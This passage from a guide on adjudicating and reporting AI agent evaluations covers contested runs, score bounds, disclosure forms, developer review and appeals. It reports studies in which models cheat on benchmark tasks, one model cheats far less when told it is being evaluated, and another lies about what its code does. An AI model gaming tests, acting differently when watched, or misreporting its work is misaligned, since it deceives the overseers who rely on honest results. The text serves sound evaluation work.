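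The best remedy is better evidence, usually from closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks. If there is no time for that, the evaluator can make a narrower claim that doesn't depend on the contested runs. In the invented evaluation, the agent passed 78% of runs on 15-minute tasks, 60% on one-hour tasks and 40% on four-hour tasks, and no ruling affects those figures. Only the rate on 16-hour tasks depends on the rulings, ranging from 22% to 38%.

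Those rates also show a problem with the 15-hour horizon. When every surface pass counts, the agent passes 62% of runs on 16-hour tasks but only 40% on four-hour ones. Agents sometimes find a longer task easier, but such a large jump is a good reason to suspect hacks. The fitted curve can't dip and then rise, so it flattens, and its crossing point moves to a much longer task length. Plotting the success rate at each length beside the curve would make this easy to see.

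A fair criticism of bounds is that they depend on unlikely rulings. If eight contested runs were independent and each had an even chance of being legitimate, all eight would be legitimate only once in 256 times. Bounds also treat a run that two of three reviewers accepted the same as one that two rejected, though the first is much more likely to be a legitimate success. Someone who dislikes a result could make it look worthless by disputing as many runs as possible.

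The reviewers' probabilities can resolve much of this complaint. Suppose they put the chances that the eight runs are legitimate at 90%, 90%, 80%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 20% and 10%. These add up to 4.4 expected successes, for a success rate of 52.2%. If the charter counts runs at 90% or above as legitimate and runs at 10% or below as hacks, five runs remain open and the bounds narrow from 50–54% to 51–53.5%. The charter also requires a specific reason for each contested run, which makes it harder to dispute many runs at once.

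The full bounds are still worth calculating. When the runs depend on one question, all eight will go the same way once somebody answers it. Reviewers' probabilities are also rough, and a narrow range built on them can be wrong if the reviewers misread the rule in the same way. The full bounds need no probabilities, so if both ends support the same decision, the evaluator can stop there. If they don't, the evaluator can use the narrower range, though here even 51–53.5% leaves this agent and its rival at 52% too close to call.

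## Reporting the result so that readers can see what it rests on

An evaluator who finds two agents too close to call still has to publish a result. Readers who would have ruled differently on a few runs should be able to change those rulings and recalculate the score. They can't do that from a percentage and a confidence interval alone.

### A reporting form, filled in

The table shows a completed form for the invented evaluation of 200 runs, in which the agent's rival scored 52%. The strict score counts all eight contested passes as failures, and the lenient score counts them as successes.

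| Entry | What the evaluator writes | What a reader could not check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate how often the agent succeeds legitimately, and whether it beats its rival | Whether the scoring suits the question |
| Rule | Version 1.0, never amended; task sheets and the agent's instructions attached | Whether the evaluator changed the rule to suit the results |
| Flow count | 200 runs: 80 failures and 120 surface passes. Reviewers read 30 random failures and found no correct work. Two adjudicators read every pass. Of 18 flagged passes, they disqualified 11, accepted two and left five contested. Of the other 102, they disqualified one, accepted 98 and left three contested | Whether any runs went missing, and how many nobody read |
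| Default | A pass stands unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Disqualified runs count as failures | Which way doubtful and disqualified runs push the score |
| Agreement | 95%, kappa 0.80, with the table of first votes | Whether other adjudicators would probably have reached a similar score |
| Scores | 50% strict, 54% lenient, 60% unadjudicated; 53% to 57% without the 12 clear hacks | How much the score depends on the rulings and on the treatment of hacks |
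| Sampling error | About seven points either side of each score | Whether more runs could change the result |
| Tipping point | Four contested passes bring the agent level with its rival, and five put it ahead. If leftover build files are off limits to both agents, it scores 50–51% and the rival 50.5%. If both may use them, it scores 53–54% and the rival 52% | How little it would take to reverse the ranking |
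| Contested runs | Six: the task sheet doesn't say whether agents may use leftover build files. One: the network record is missing. One: the output may be fitted to a test case. Votes and cited steps attached | Whether the doubts are reasonable, and whether they share a cause |
| Outside influence | The developer read the draft and removed two confidential file names. No ruling changed | Whether the developer shaped the result |

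The agreement entry needs the adjudicators' first votes beside it:

| | Second adjudicator: legitimate | Second: not settled | Second: disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adjudicator: legitimate | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| First: not settled | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| First: disqualified | 2 | 0 | 12 |

The ranking depends on eight of the 120 passes: the six on which the adjudicators disagreed and the two that both left unsettled. They agreed on 114 passes and were about equally strict, disqualifying 14 and 13, so a reader who saw only the kappa would have too much confidence in the ranking.

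The flow count also shows that nobody read 50 of the failed runs, which can't be seen from any of the scores. Reviewers found no correct work in the 30 they did read, but at 95% confidence, up to six of the unread runs could still have been wrongly failed. If there were six, the lenient score would be 57%.

Without a flow count, readers can't compare hacking rates either. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 Cybench puzzles under three sets of instructions. Under the most permissive set, the models made 506 runs and passed about 210, and about 78 of those passes involved cheating. Passes that involved cheating were therefore 15% of runs and 37% of passes. If failed attempts to cheat also count, the rate is 33% of runs. All three figures are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline.

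The instructions belong in the report because a single line can change the result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on an environment built to tempt models into cheating. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Two evaluators with the same tasks and legitimacy rule could therefore publish very different scores for Fable 5.2 if only one of them included that line.

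When a language model does the scoring, Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the scorer's input, marking criteria and decision. Without these, a reader can see that a run passed but can't tell whether the scorer had the evidence to pass it.

### Writing the headline

The filled-in form supports this headline: "The agent succeeded legitimately in 50% to 54% of 200 runs, depending on how many of the eight contested passes are counted. This is too close to its rival's result to rank the two agents."

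The headline "Agent passes 60% of runs, eight points ahead of rival" would mislead readers. The 60% is the agent's actual score before adjudication, but it includes 12 clear hacks, and the rival's score is from after adjudication. The problem with "Agent takes the lead with 54%" is harder to notice because the lenient score is defensible, but this headline still leaves out the tipping point.

A headline can also show that a score depends on the scoring rules without giving any numbers, as in eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The article explains that a time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can keep running. Evaluators should include a similar clarification in the first paragraph of their own reports, because reporters misinterpret the metric. The gentic.news article on GPT-5.4 described the time horizon as how long a model can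 work autonomously, a misreading that METR (2026) had already corrected in January.

### One figure, a range or no figure

If every relevant treatment leads to the same conclusion, the evaluator should publish a single figure, taken from the treatment named in the charter, with a range. If the treatments lead to different conclusions but all give usable measurements, the evaluator should publish only the range. If the conclusion depends on results that the tasks can't measure, either because the estimate lies far beyond the longest task or because a treatment leaves too little data, the evaluator should endorse no figure.

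| Case | Does the conclusion survive every treatment? | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| The invented agent, for a customer who needs at least 40% | Yes | 50%, with the range up to 54% and the sampling error |
| The invented agent against its rival | No, but every score is usable | 50% to 54%, and no ranking |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for METR's assessment of risk | Yes | One time horizon with a range |
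| GPT-5.6 Sol, for its place among leading models | No, and one estimate is far beyond the longest task | The result under each treatment, none endorsed |

Whether a reader needs results under both treatments of the hacks can depend on what they use the evaluation for. The single time horizon and range that METR gave for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were enough for its conclusion about risk, which held under either treatment. Someone measuring progress since GPT-5 needed results under both treatments, because the newer model's lead was about 25 minutes under one and an hour and a half under the other.

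Evaluators sometimes have to withhold a figure even when cheating isn't the problem. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Instead of giving a figure, METR judged that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's mistakes, such as misreading detailed instructions, and partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic. Readers can't recalculate such a judgement, so the evaluator should list the evidence for it as carefully as it would list contested runs.

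An evaluator who may decline to publish a single figure could use a few contested runs as an excuse to bury an unwelcome score. To prevent this, the charter can set the conditions for withholding the figure before anyone sees the results, and the report can still print the score under each treatment of those runs, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone may then quote whichever score suits them, but readers can find the others.

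### What current reports disclose

METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives robustness checks their own section and puts diagnostics for the time horizon in an appendix. Both are good places to report the results under each treatment of cheating. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol defines cheating, describes two examples, gives the time horizon under three treatments and warns that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It doesn't give the number of cheating runs, how many runs were reviewed, or how often reviewers disagreed. Readers can see that the treatment of cheating greatly affects the time horizon, but not whether a different reviewer would have disqualified the same runs. METR had published more of this information for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, giving the number of runs,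 flags and confirmed hacks.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests and risks, includes a summary by METR (2026). METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, training a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had been able to edit the text. That disclosure helps readers judge how independent the assessment was, but it doesn't let them redo any rulings on whether a success was legitimate.

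System cards can leave out adjudication. Kouremetis reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave pass rates near 100% on Cybench without an audit for cheating. In his own tests, the average model passed 41.5% of runs under the permissive instructions but only 26.1% without cheating. That gap gives readers a reason to want an audit, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's figures were inflated, because the agents in his tests could search the web and the effect differed greatly between models.

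Kouremetis's own report is a better model. It gives both rates, prints the instructions, and labels failed attempts to cheat separately from other failures. A model judge and a pattern-matching program checked every transcript, the judge looked again wherever they disagreed, and a person resolved what remained. But none of the five labels covers contested runs. Any pass with signs of cheating counts as cheated, even if the agent might have solved the puzzle without the forbidden step, so 26.1% may be too low. The permissive instructions also let models search the web, yet looking up a solution still counted as cheating. That is fair when measuring ability but not when measuring misconduct, and readers can work this out only because he published the instructions.

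CAISI recommends that evaluators share their transcripts, or a representative subset if they need to keep some tasks secret. It suggests that those who can share neither at least describe how they configured the tests and reviewed the transcripts. It doesn't ask for agreement figures or for scores under more than one treatment. For runs that involve cheating, CAISI suggests discarding them when they are rare and having a model judge mark them as failures when they are common. Both methods can be reasonable, but they estimate different things, so readers can't tell how a score was calculated just from knowing that the evaluator followed CAISI's advice.

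Of these examples, the public leaderboard for SWE-bench gives readers the strongest check. Its repository holds the transcripts of submitted runs, so when people discovered that agents could find fixes in a project's history, outsiders could measure the effect on existing results. According to CAISI, the benchmark's documentation was less clear about the intended configuration. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access and learned only from other people's transcripts that they ran it without. Even when everything is published, readers have a lot of work to do if nobody has summarised the rules and rulings.

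### When transcripts can't be public

A transcript may contain the answer to a task the evaluator wants to reuse, a developer's confidential material, or a working method for cheating on the test. Publishing it can spoil the test, since future models may train on the transcript or find it while attempting the task. For similar reasons, CAISI suggests releasing solution files only on request.

Removing the sensitive passages works when they don't matter to the ruling. In a contested run they often do, because the doubtful step may be the one that reveals the answer. The evaluator can then publish a general description of that step, such as "the agent opened a file that may have contained part of the solution", along with the votes and the reason for the doubt. Readers can still recalculate the score, but they have to trust the evaluator's description.

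An independent auditor can check the description. The auditor should get every transcript, task sheet and vote, and should choose which runs to read without consulting the evaluator or the developer. The agreement should let the auditor publish, without anyone's approval, how many rulings they would change in each direction and the resulting score. The auditor would not disclose the answers or other confidential details.

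The audit has to be large enough to test the claim. In the invented evaluation, an auditor might reread all 20 disqualified and contested passes and a random 30 of the 100 accepted ones. If the auditor found nothing wrong with those 30, up to eight of the 100 could still be bad, at 95% confidence. Eight passes are worth four points, as much as all the contested runs together. Rereading 60 accepted passes and finding no problem would lower the limit to three. At half an hour per pass, rereading those 60 and the other 20 would take 40 hours.

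Releasing the processed data is an easier addition. ErnestScribbler, an outside analyst, used such data to retest METR's time-horizon trend and published the code. But he had to ask METR for more data to find out whether it had timed more skilled people on its harder tasks, which might distort the trend. For adjudication, a file with one row per run could list the task, the agent, the scorer's result, each vote and the final ruling. Anyone could then recompute every figure in the form, and the file wouldn't need to reveal any answers.

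### What a developer may change

Outside evaluators often depend on a developer for early access, and the developer may want control over the report in return. The terms vary. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review didn't change the report's conclusions or tone, but warns that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

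Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they made only minor changes after its comments. Anthropic did use its right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and to say whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

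That last arrangement is the most useful for adjudication because it shows readers where they are relying on trust. An evaluator could reasonably let a developer check a draft for confidential information and factual errors within a fixed period, but not edit the rulings or scores. In the report, the evaluator would list each redaction by type and say whether any ruling depended on it. Readers would also find it easier to believe that nothing important changed if someone outside both organisations held a copy of the draft from before the review.

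### Appeals in both directions

Developers know their models and tools well, so they may be right when they think an adjudicator misread a transcript. But if only developers can appeal, they will challenge only the rulings they dislike. On a general benchmark, they usually challenge disqualifications, so successful appeals raise the score. On a test for a dangerous capability, a developer might prefer a low score and challenge the accepted passes.

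Mistakes occur in both directions. When peralice tested Fable 5.2 on a set of environments, the model's account of its work was so convincing that the few flagged runs looked like grader errors. A closer reading showed that the model had lied about its solutions. The numbers in its code differed from the ones it had described, and the differences changed what the solutions did. An appeal that relied on the model's account might have led to those runs being counted as passes again.

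The following procedure gives both kinds of error a chance of correction:

1. Before publication, the coordinator gives each developer the rulings on its own model's runs, with the cited steps, and allows ten working days for appeals. An independent challenger, appointed under the charter, gets the same material and the same time to contest rulings that the developer has no reason to question.
2. An appeal must point to something in the record or the task sheet that would change the ruling. Evidence that the model can solve the task on another occasion doesn't count, because the ruling is about this run.
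3. The coordinator turns the appeal into a neutral question, such as whether the submitted work relied on a particular file. Two adjudicators who haven't seen the run answer it, without knowing who appealed or what the first ruling was. The coordinator mixes in some runs that nobody has appealed.
4. The new ruling replaces the old one only if both adjudicators agree on it. If they disagree with each other, the run becomes contested. A developer's objection alone doesn't make a run contested, but the report prints a short statement of it.
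5. If the appeal reveals an unclear rule, the committee uses the charter's amendment procedure and applies the new wording to every agent.
6. The report gives the number of appeals in each direction, how many succeeded, and the score before and after.

Suppose the developer of the invented agent appeals five of the 12 disqualifications and wins one, while the challenger contests five of the accepted passes and also wins one. The strict score stays at 50%, but without the challenger it would have risen to 50.5%. If leftover build files are off limits to both agents, that half point would bring the agent's strict score level with the rival's 50.5%.

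After publication, anyone with access to the transcripts should be able to appeal on the same terms. If a ruling changes, the evaluator should issue a new version of the report, keep the old one available and recalculate every affected comparison. METR (2026) describes a correction to its statistical model that lowered time horizon estimates for recent AI models by up to 20% but had less effect on estimates for earlier models. A reader who compared an old figure for one model with a corrected figure for another could mistake the correction for a difference in ability.
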